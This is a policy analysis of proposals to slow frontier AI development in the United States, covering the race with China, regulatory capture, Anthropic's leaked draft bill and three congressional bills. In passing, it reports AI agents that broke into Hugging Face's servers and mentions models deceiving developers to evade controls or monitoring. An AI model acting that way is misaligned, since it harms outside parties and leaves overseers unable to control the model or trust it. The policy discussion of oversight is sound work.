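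It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. The plan is about spreading AI through the economy, and the government has not tried to pool the country's computing for one large effort. China is therefore less likely to exploit an American slowdown immediately. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and the government could change its plans after seeing what automated research could do.

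### Would slowing American companies slow China too?

Chinese companies can learn from American ones by distilling their models (training their own models on the American models' answers), stealing model weights or the methods behind them, reading published research, and hiring people who have worked at American companies. If much of China's progress comes from these channels, slower progress at the American frontier would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. The AI Futures Project gives this as one of its main reasons for supporting domestic rules, and *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports a similar argument.

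The evidence shows that information leaks, but not how much of China's progress depends on those leaks. In 2023 someone stole details of OpenAI's internal work, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked and led to many derivative models. Abiri also notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied at Chinese universities as undergraduates, and that researchers often change employers. But DeepSeek's efficient methods suggest that Chinese engineers can make progress on their own, partly because a chip shortage forced them to. If they depend less on copying than the AI Futures Project believes, a halt would use up the American lead in less than a year.

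Some proposed rules would do little to limit copying. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, a Chinese company could start distilling a new American model on the day of its release and use the copy for AI research while the original developer was still waiting to use its own model that way. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has the same problem on a smaller scale. A cap on computing for capability research avoids this problem because it delays the better model for everyone.

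Rules that make companies publish research raise a similar concern. The AI Futures Project is reluctant to make American companies publish anything beyond safety research unless China does the same, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

An American standard would not stop a Chinese company from releasing an "open-weight" model, one whose weights are published, and nobody can recall such a model after its release. A test before release therefore protects the public from misuse only until someone publishes an equally capable model. If a Chinese developer six months behind the frontier did so, criminals could soon have abilities that American rules had kept from them for only half a year, though defenders could use that time to fix software flaws.

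### Could a slowdown make the lead more secure?

American companies are far from able to keep out a major state's spies. If they race to build a superhuman model and China steals the weights, the United States leads only for as long as the theft takes. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

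For example, suppose American companies could build such a model in 12 months at full speed, but China would steal it a month later, leaving them a one-month lead. If they took 20 months and protected the model from theft, and China needed 24 months to build its own, their lead would be four months. These numbers are invented, and if China needed only 18 months, it would finish two months ahead.

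The argument also works only if companies spend the extra time on security. The group that drafted rules for security level 5 wants companies to be able to adopt them by 2028 or 2029, so a year's delay starting in 2027 might be just long enough to adopt them. A rule that limited training without requiring better security would give up some of the lead and leave the models easy to steal.

Stronger security would not stop distillation, which does not require access to a model's weights. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if protection against theft and distillation is weak, it may be better to slow down earlier, while there is less worth copying.

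### Could America speed up again in time?

Under the AI Futures Project's fallback, American companies could accelerate again if China seemed about to take over, but the government would first have to notice. Public tests compare only released models, so they would miss a stronger one that a Chinese company kept to itself. American companies hold models back too, so the true lead could be larger or smaller than the measured lead.

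The rule would then have to be easy to reverse. Under a limit on research computing, companies would still own their chips and could move many of them from customers back to research fairly quickly. After a complete pause, they would have no partly trained model to finish, and training a new one could take months. If automated research let China make several months' progress in a few weeks, even a short delay in lifting the rule could be too long.

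Accelerating would also bring back the dangers of racing, perhaps with less time to handle them. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The same could happen in the United States if companies kept adding chips while a rule limited research.

For these reasons, the timing of a slowdown matters as much as its length. The group would start slowing companies sharply at about the time AI fully automates programming, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner. Starting early could use up the lead before the most dangerous stage, while waiting makes it more likely that the government will change its mind or recognize that stage too late. They all support trying a moderate slowdown now so that the government learns how to run one.

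The group also suggests adjusting the permitted level of risk based on what China does. The United States would tighten its limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This would meet much of the objection, but it would also give American companies a reason to exaggerate China's progress.

### Is the race an excuse?

Critics say technology companies already invoke China to resist regulation, and AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) described how they had done so to fight antitrust and privacy laws. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021, former defense and intelligence officials sent Congress a letter with a similar warning, and Politico found that all twelve signers had ties to organizations linked to or funded by big technology companies. AI Now Institute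 also points out that China was itself getting tougher on Alibaba and Tencent at the time.

Transformer found the same tactic in the debate over AI safety. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, so it has a stake in the argument too.

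All this is good evidence that companies use fear of China to oppose rules they dislike, including rules that had little to do with advanced AI. It doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since a company can make a correct argument for selfish reasons. The criticism also fits the debate over a slowdown less well, because Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September, while Trump and Johnson cited China in reply.

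Abiri goes further and rejects all three premises that he says the argument needs: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that being first makes the country safer despite the new dangers.

On the first point, the narrowing gap in test scores supports him, with the limits already mentioned. But if leads disappear within months, the United States gives up less by slowing down, though it also has less time before China catches up.

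His evidence on the second premise comes mostly from other industries. A British program that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. These examples suggest that a well-funded testing office with clear deadlines need not delay companies much. They do not help the case for a speed limit, because its purpose is to slow companies down.

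The third premise is the hardest to settle. People who think a rushed American model is likely to escape control will not be much reassured that it is American. But someone who thinks escape is unlikely and expects China to use a lead aggressively could reasonably accept more risk to stay ahead. Better figures on the size of the lead would not resolve this disagreement.

### What would need an agreement with China?

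China might restrain its companies without an agreement, because it has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around the technology. China has also required security assessments of generative AI services since 2023, and regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. But the final 2023 rules dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. They focus on the content that services provide to the public, so China would need a new kind of rule to match an American limit on the speed of AI development.

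After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline. If runaway American agents broke into Chinese computers, for example, a warning could keep the accident from looking like an attack. But warnings can go out only as fast as companies notice what their models are doing, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Requiring American companies to monitor their models and report incidents promptly would make the channel more useful.

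In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

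Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control when he and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, but that is weak evidence of a real limit. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

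Limits on chip exports complicate any deal with China. Amodei wants to combine a slower pace at home with continued limits on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Those limits could preserve the lead that would let American companies slow down without falling behind, but they also give Beijing reason to distrust the offer. *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's plan by warning against fear-mongering and confrontation. The Chinese experts Qi quoted considered the whole American debate an attempt to contain their country.

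The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic rules alone could provide at most a year or so of extra time, whereas an agreement with China could provide years and perhaps decades. An agreement would also be much harder to enforce. American inspectors can question a company's employees and rely on whistleblowers, but a government might tamper with its own data centers or hide some of them. The two countries would need inspectors whom both trusted, and probably devices attached to data center networks to check what the chips were doing. Without these, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped. Engineers could develop and test the devices in American data centers while a domestic rule was in force, before any agreement.

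## Could such rules be captured by companies or misused by the government?

Some critics agree that AI companies are racing dangerously but distrust the proposed standards. Many fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or the officials meant to restrain it. Others fear that a government with power over AI companies would use that power to reward its friends and punish its opponents.

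In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, as an example of capture. The Board went 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier, meaning a major airline on the main routes. It could protect the existing airlines just by rejecting applicants. An AI agency that decided which companies could train models would have similar power. An agency that let any company train models if it met set conditions would have less, though expensive conditions can also keep newcomers out.

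### Karpf's case against Amodei

Amodei acknowledges that his calls for regulation have drawn accusations of regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and believes Amodei is sincere about it, but thinks this concern comes second to Anthropic's business. Karpf argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also argues that the testing and auditing Amodei wants the government to require would cost Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, which already does both.

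Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the law puts them inside banks and the government can impose heavy fines. Without that force, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Part of the problem is pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work there for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at the company. Matching the salaries would take a lot of money, which he expects to come from people who have also invested in Anthropic.

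Amodei's November principles would address part of this problem by making embedded evaluators mandatory and letting the government block a model. The pay gap is harder to close. Congress could bar evaluators from joining a company for a few years after inspecting it, but that would make evaluators even harder to recruit.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, prefers a more hostile kind of regulation, arguing that companies would slow down by themselves if they were liable, and faced ruinous fines, when their products hacked websites. The advantage is that the companies would not write the rules. But fines come after the harm, and an agency able to fine a company out of existence would be dangerous under a president who disliked that company.

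Distrust of the companies can lead to different politics. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, warned that the rules those two companies want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from an oligopoly, which makes his warning more credible.

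### Depending on a few national champions

Companies can also gain influence over a government by becoming indispensable to it. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper, Sitaraman and Pascal criticize the idea that the United States should rely on a few dominant AI companies, largely free of rules on market power, to beat China. A government with no other supplier has to accept high prices and may lose a critical service if an executive disagrees with its policy. They cite Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. An agency that needs a company's models for defense may likewise hesitate to halt that company's research.

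Sitaraman and Pascal also doubt that the champions would always serve the national interest. Most big technology companies operate in China, depend on it for hardware, or have tried to enter its market. Defenders of dominant companies often cite Bell Labs, the inventive laboratory of the telephone monopoly AT&T. But regulators controlled AT&T's rates and gave it public duties, so Bell Labs is better evidence for regulating a powerful company than for leaving it unregulated.

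The paper recommends "public AI", in which the government would own data centers, develop models and hire its own experts. The government would also regulate private companies somewhat like utilities, for example by making cloud providers serve all customers on equal terms. Having its own experts would help prevent capture because officials would not have to rely on companies to tell them what is safe or feasible. However, frontier models are very expensive, and the government already struggles to pay for a small testing office.

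More competition could also speed up the race, as it does in Gan's model. Measures that help new companies enter the market would therefore be safer if a common rule already limited the pace.

### Who would pay for a security rule?

Supporters of national security standards reply that strict rules bind the leading companies most, and that Congress can exempt small ones. To judge these replies, suppose the government requires strong protection for model weights. In this invented example, the protection costs every company $300 million a year for secure buildings and vetted staff, plus 2% of its spending.

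| | Leader | Challenger | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $30 billion | $3 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the rule | $900 million | $360 million | $302 million |
| Cost as a share of spending | 3% | 12% | 302% |

The leader would pay the most money but the smallest share of its spending, and the start-up could not survive the rule. If Congress exempted companies that spend less than $500 million a year, the start-up would pay nothing. But the challenger, which is more likely to threaten the leader, would still pay four times as large a share of its spending as the leader. A start-up whose annual spending reached $500 million would owe $310 million, or 62% of that spending. Congress could phase in the requirement, or the government could build secure data centers and rent space in them to smaller companies.

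An exemption based on spending could also leave a dangerous model unprotected, since a small company may find a cheap way to build one. A threshold based on what the model can do would match the rules to the danger more closely, but some small companies would then have to pay to comply.

Limits on speed affect companies differently. Suppose a leader has a million chips and a rival has 250,000. A rule that capped research at 5% of computing would leave them 50,000 and 12,500 chips for research, so the leader would keep its four-to-one advantage. If the rule instead allowed each company 50,000 research chips, the rival could match the leader. A capability threshold also binds the leader most, at least initially, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while others catch up. By contrast, a complete pause on improving models would protect the leader's product from being overtaken.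 So it is a bad sign if a leading company supports only the limits that preserve its lead.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

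Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found much in Anthropic's draft bill to suggest that the company's business interests had won. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of failing to block it. It would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

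Hashim also credited the draft with good provisions on security and automated AI research, and attributed its weaknesses to Anthropic's fear of a "capricious executive branch". That fear is reasonable after the government's actions against the company in 2026, and it may explain the demanding court procedure, but it does not explain the weak rules for evaluators. A company worried about political enemies should want evaluators to meet strict qualifications, because a hostile official would then find their judgment harder to dismiss.

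Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. He promised to revise the section on state law and pointed out that the draft's threshold for harm came from California law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects most of it. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak, which shows that outsiders can influence a company's draft rule if they get to read it.

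### A review process the public cannot read

National security law lets officials act quickly, keep their reasons secret and decide cases with few fixed rules. Those powers are useful against a spy or an urgent cyberattack. But they also make it hard for a company to know whether a standard applies equally to its rivals, who may have received secret exemptions. A company that suspects they have will be less willing to slow down.

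The Trump administration's process for reviewing frontier models shows the problem. Officials finished the voluntary framework required by the June executive order by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies got to read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out.

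On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. The groups included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and how the process worked. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies capture the process and entrench their models. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing a law. By mid-October the administration still had not published it. Conner (2026) called the system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

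The June order also has the NSA help several other agencies write the classified test of hacking ability, and it lets the NSA's director alone decide which models meet the standard. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes separating these two jobs. No outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes, which might delay a harmless model unnecessarily or let a dangerous one escape review. Developers can't check whether the NSA treats them all alike, so they have less reason to volunteer their models.

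The memo also objects that the order sets no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access, and warns that the government could favor companies it already has relationships with. It cites a federal cybersecurity partnership founded in 2021, which also had no clear membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest technology and security companies.

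The Federation's memo proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, test the models and report to the NSA, whose director would still decide. These centers do not depend on AI companies for money, which largely avoids Karpf's Arthur Andersen problem. They would need roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, several times CAISI's budget. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also sponsors the centers, so they would be better protected from company pressure than from government pressure.

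### Which limits are easiest to abuse?

A government can more easily single out a company when a rule depends on judgment. The AI Futures Project compared a limit on computing with a ceiling on estimated risk. The computing limit applies equally to every company, so officials cannot use it to punish just one. They might take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could check the company's records against the limit. Under a risk ceiling, an assessor could exaggerate or understate a company's risk, and it would be very hard to prove that the judgment was biased.

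For example, suppose the ceiling on risk is 1% a month and three assessors estimate a company's risk at 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.2%. If the estimates count equally, the average is 0.9% and the company may continue. If the government gives the most worried assessor 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the average becomes 1.02% and the company has to slow down. The AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which would help prevent misuse. The government should also fix the weights before it sees the estimates.

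Officials could still design a uniform limit to hurt a particular company. For example, a rule reserving 70% of computing for customers would be easy to meet for a company with many customers and hard for one with few. But officials would have to set that number openly, and it would also bind the companies they favored. Because people can honestly disagree about which work counts as research, officials could also hide favoritism in how they classify it.

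People who mainly fear a careless company may still prefer a risk ceiling, while those who mainly fear a vindictive government have good reason to accept the cruder limit.

### Safeguards and their costs

Congress could limit selective enforcement in several ways, but each would cost some secrecy or speed.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would make harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Changing the standard for one company | Spies and companies learn what the tests look for |
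| Deadlines for decisions | Stalling a company that officials dislike | Less time to investigate a difficult case |
| Appeal to a court | Blocking a model on weak evidence | Delay, and more people who see secrets |
| Reports to Congress | Treating companies unequally in secret | Staff time, and a greater chance of leaks |

The government could announce which abilities trigger a review and what happens next, while keeping the hacking problems used in the tests secret. NIST could write public criteria for trusted partners for an estimated $2.5 million, according to the Federation's memo, so money is not much of an obstacle.

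OpenAI's blueprint would let a company release its model if the government missed a deadline, which carries the risks Khan described. If the model stayed blocked instead, officials could punish a company by doing nothing. Khan's time-limited extension would be a reasonable compromise, especially if officials had to explain the delay in writing.

The timing of court review matters most in an emergency. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in over about three days, so a judge who took a week to rule would have been too late. But if court review comes months after the government acts, a company could lose much of its business before it wins its case.

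Workplace safety law, which Cimino cited as a comparison, offers a compromise. In an emergency, the government can get a court order without first notifying the employer, but the order lasts at most five days. An AI law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to persuade a judge within five days to extend the suspension. If such a law had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its restriction on Anthropic's models by June 17. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but a company cannot rebut that evidence unless its lawyers have the security clearances to see it.

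Reports to Congress would be too slow to help a company whose model is already off the market, but they could reveal a pattern across cases. A classified report could list every model the government reviewed, how long each review took and what officials decided. If one company's models always took three times as long as its rivals', congressional committees could ask why. Committees controlled by the president's party might not press for an answer, so the law should require officials to send the report to the minority party's members too.

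## What would the bills before Congress require, and can they pass?

A binding limit on the speed of AI development would almost certainly need an act of Congress. By early December 2026, members had put forward three detailed bills to regulate frontier AI. One, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast companies improve their models. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which makes a law more likely, but President Trump opposes new restrictions on AI companies and can veto any bill that imposes them.

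### Three bills with a common outline

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. It began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) circulated for comment. On July 23 they introduced the part about frontier AI as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

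The other two are newer and stricter. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

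| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| What a company needs | To meet federal safety standards | Government approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Tests before internal use | Yes | Approval applies to release | No binding standard to meet |
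| Limit on speed | CAISI could require one | None directly | None directly |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Republican sponsor | One | None | None |

Anthropic invited the evaluators who now work inside the company. SAFE would give government evaluators a legal right to work inside every frontier company and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In September, Schiff argued for compulsory monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but thought it would take a law to make every company accept them.

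MONITOR and FRONTIER leave the testing to independent verification organizations. Under the June draft of FRONTIER, these verifiers would watch for risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The piece argues for licensing private verifiers, rather than only giving CAISI more money, because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competing verifiers might well invent better tests than one small office, but they might also compete to be the least demanding auditor. SAFE avoids that danger by using government staff.

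SAFE would also punish companies after the fact. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties for violations, and liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against other people or companies. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have made OpenAI pay for the July attack without proving that OpenAI had been careless, although that depends on the final wording. David Sacks rejected the companies' request for an antitrust waiver and prefers liability to government approval, so he might find this the easiest part of the bill to accept.

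### The clause on growth in capabilities

SAFE is the only bill of the three that deals directly with pacing. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

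The main input is computing power. CAISI could cap the share of computing that a company devotes to capability research, as Dean and Larsen propose, or fix the number of chips it may use. CAISI might even count an AI model as an input when the model helps build its successor, though a company's lawyers would probably dispute this. Under that reading, CAISI could impose a waiting period like Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

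A bound on capabilities would be harder to apply than a bound on computing. CAISI might say, for example, that no company's best model may gain more than a certain number of points a year on an index of benchmark results. Everyone would first have to accept the index, and Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with other measures shows how much the choice of measure matters. Bounds on computing would therefore probably come first.

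The clause permits CAISI to limit growth but does not require it to. Under a president who opposed slowing down, CAISI could leave the power unused for years. The clause also has companies "specify" the bounds, which could mean that each one proposes its own. It would produce a common rule only if CAISI held every company to the same bounds.

### One model under three bills

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1. It wants its researchers to start building a successor with it on April 1, and it wants to start selling the model on July 1. An official evaluation takes 45 days, and the company does not request one until the day it hoped to go ahead.

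Under SAFE, the evaluators have to test the model before the company uses it internally, so the researchers can't use it until May 16 and work on the successor starts a month and a half late. The company can still sell the model on July 1 if the same evaluation covers the release.

Under MONITOR, the researchers can start on April 1, because the company needs approval only for the release. Sales begin on August 15 instead of July 1. The company loses revenue, but its next model is still on schedule.

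Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organization evaluates the model, but the model does not have to meet a binding federal standard. The company keeps both of its dates unless the government decides that the model is dangerous and blocks it.

A well-organized company could shorten these delays by submitting the model on March 1. The evaluation would then end on April 15, which would delay the researchers by two weeks under SAFE and would not delay the company under MONITOR. For models that pass, neither bill would slow the race much.

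The bills differ more when a model fails. SAFE could bar the company's own researchers from using the model until the company had fixed the problem, and every competitor would face the same restriction. Under MONITOR, the company could not sell the model, but it could keep using it to build the next one and might decide not to fix the problem. MONITOR would therefore protect the public from a dangerous product better than it would restrain automated AI research.

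SAFE would also need far more testers than CAISI's budget allows, and late tests would hold up research as well as sales.

### Which companies count

A common rule has to cover every serious competitor, but its definitions can easily leave one out. Under the June draft, a company counted as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The comparable laws in California and New York use revenue only to identify large developers, which have extra duties.

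*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* points out that the federal definition might benefit a company like Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and has plenty of money but no products to sell. Such a company can put nearly all of its computing power into research. If a speed limit covered its rivals but not the company, investors would have good reason to move their money to it. Congress could prevent this by basing the definition on spending or computing power.

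The June draft also shows how much can depend on the definition of an incident. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, and smaller ones to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. FPF found that, unlike the state laws, the draft counted some events as incidents even if they caused no harm, so companies would have had to report some near misses. But it left out cases, covered by the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception is among the earliest warnings that a company is losing control of a model.

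### A ban, a kill switch and a testing program

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If so, companies would struggle to comply because they already sell models with the forbidden traits.

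The bill would stop American companies from racing one another, since none could continue. It would also carry the greatest risk that China would catch up, which Congress is unlikely to accept soon. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would come close to what SAFE already lets CAISI do, but it would not depend on the agency's willingness to act.

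Some bipartisan bills are more modest. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A shutdown would have been useful on the weekend when OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, if someone had noticed them. The bill would not slow a company whose models appeared safe.

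The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. The results are meant to give Congress a basis for later rules. Hawley thinks the administration already does some of this informally and wants to "put a little more process around it".

### Would Trump sign one?

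On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which relies on voluntary commitments.

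Trump has a point about existing powers, since his Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within days of their release. But those powers apply to one company at a time, and none clearly covers the speed of research.

The administration's practice is also stricter than its rhetoric. OpenAI limited its June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the episode as de facto government approval of new models. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe MONITOR's licensing as a formal version of what the administration already does.

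That similarity could make MONITOR either easier or harder for Trump to accept. A law would give his officials firmer legal ground for delaying a model, and the Accord says that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. But a law would also bring fixed criteria, reports and probably appeals. A president who can already get most of what he wants with a phone call has little reason to accept a formal procedure instead. He would have even less reason to sign SAFE, which would create a power to slow companies down, because he has said that they should stay ahead of China.

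### The Republican leadership and the Senate floor

Republican leaders in Congress were mostly cautious about AI legislation that autumn rather than hostile to it. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could police themselves. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would "get any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI measure to reach a vote in that work period. Senator Thom Tillis, who is retiring, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the rules first and Congress to then make some of them law. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI in any depth at their policy lunch that week.

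The Senate can pass a bill without debate if a senator asks for unanimous consent and no other senator objects. On September 29, the day of the White House Accord, a single objection blocked an attempt to pass a bill on mandatory reviews of AI models this way. After an objection, supporters can still use the ordinary procedure, but it takes days of the Senate's time and usually 60 votes, and the majority leader has to think the bill is worth the effort.

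The House has a similar bottleneck. Its committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September the leadership had brought none of them to the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Committee approval evidently carries little political risk for members. A floor vote would have put every member on record, and Republicans would have been voting on something their president opposed.

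### State laws and rival committees

The original FRONTIER bill would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that dates from the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group immediately criticized the draft for doing too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make the country worse off overall.

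His argument depends on how strong the federal rules are. If Congress replaced California's law with a stronger one, little would be lost. If it passed a weak law and stopped the states from acting, companies could face fewer restrictions than before, and three years is a long time in AI. For this reason, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption when the federal standard is too weak.

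Companies reply that 50 sets of rules would be expensive and contradictory. They have a point about cost, but Congress does not need to preempt state laws for competitors to face a common rule. A state law binds them equally if it applies to every frontier company doing business in the state. A strict California law could restrain racing even if Congress did nothing, as long as no company could escape it by moving its researchers to Texas.

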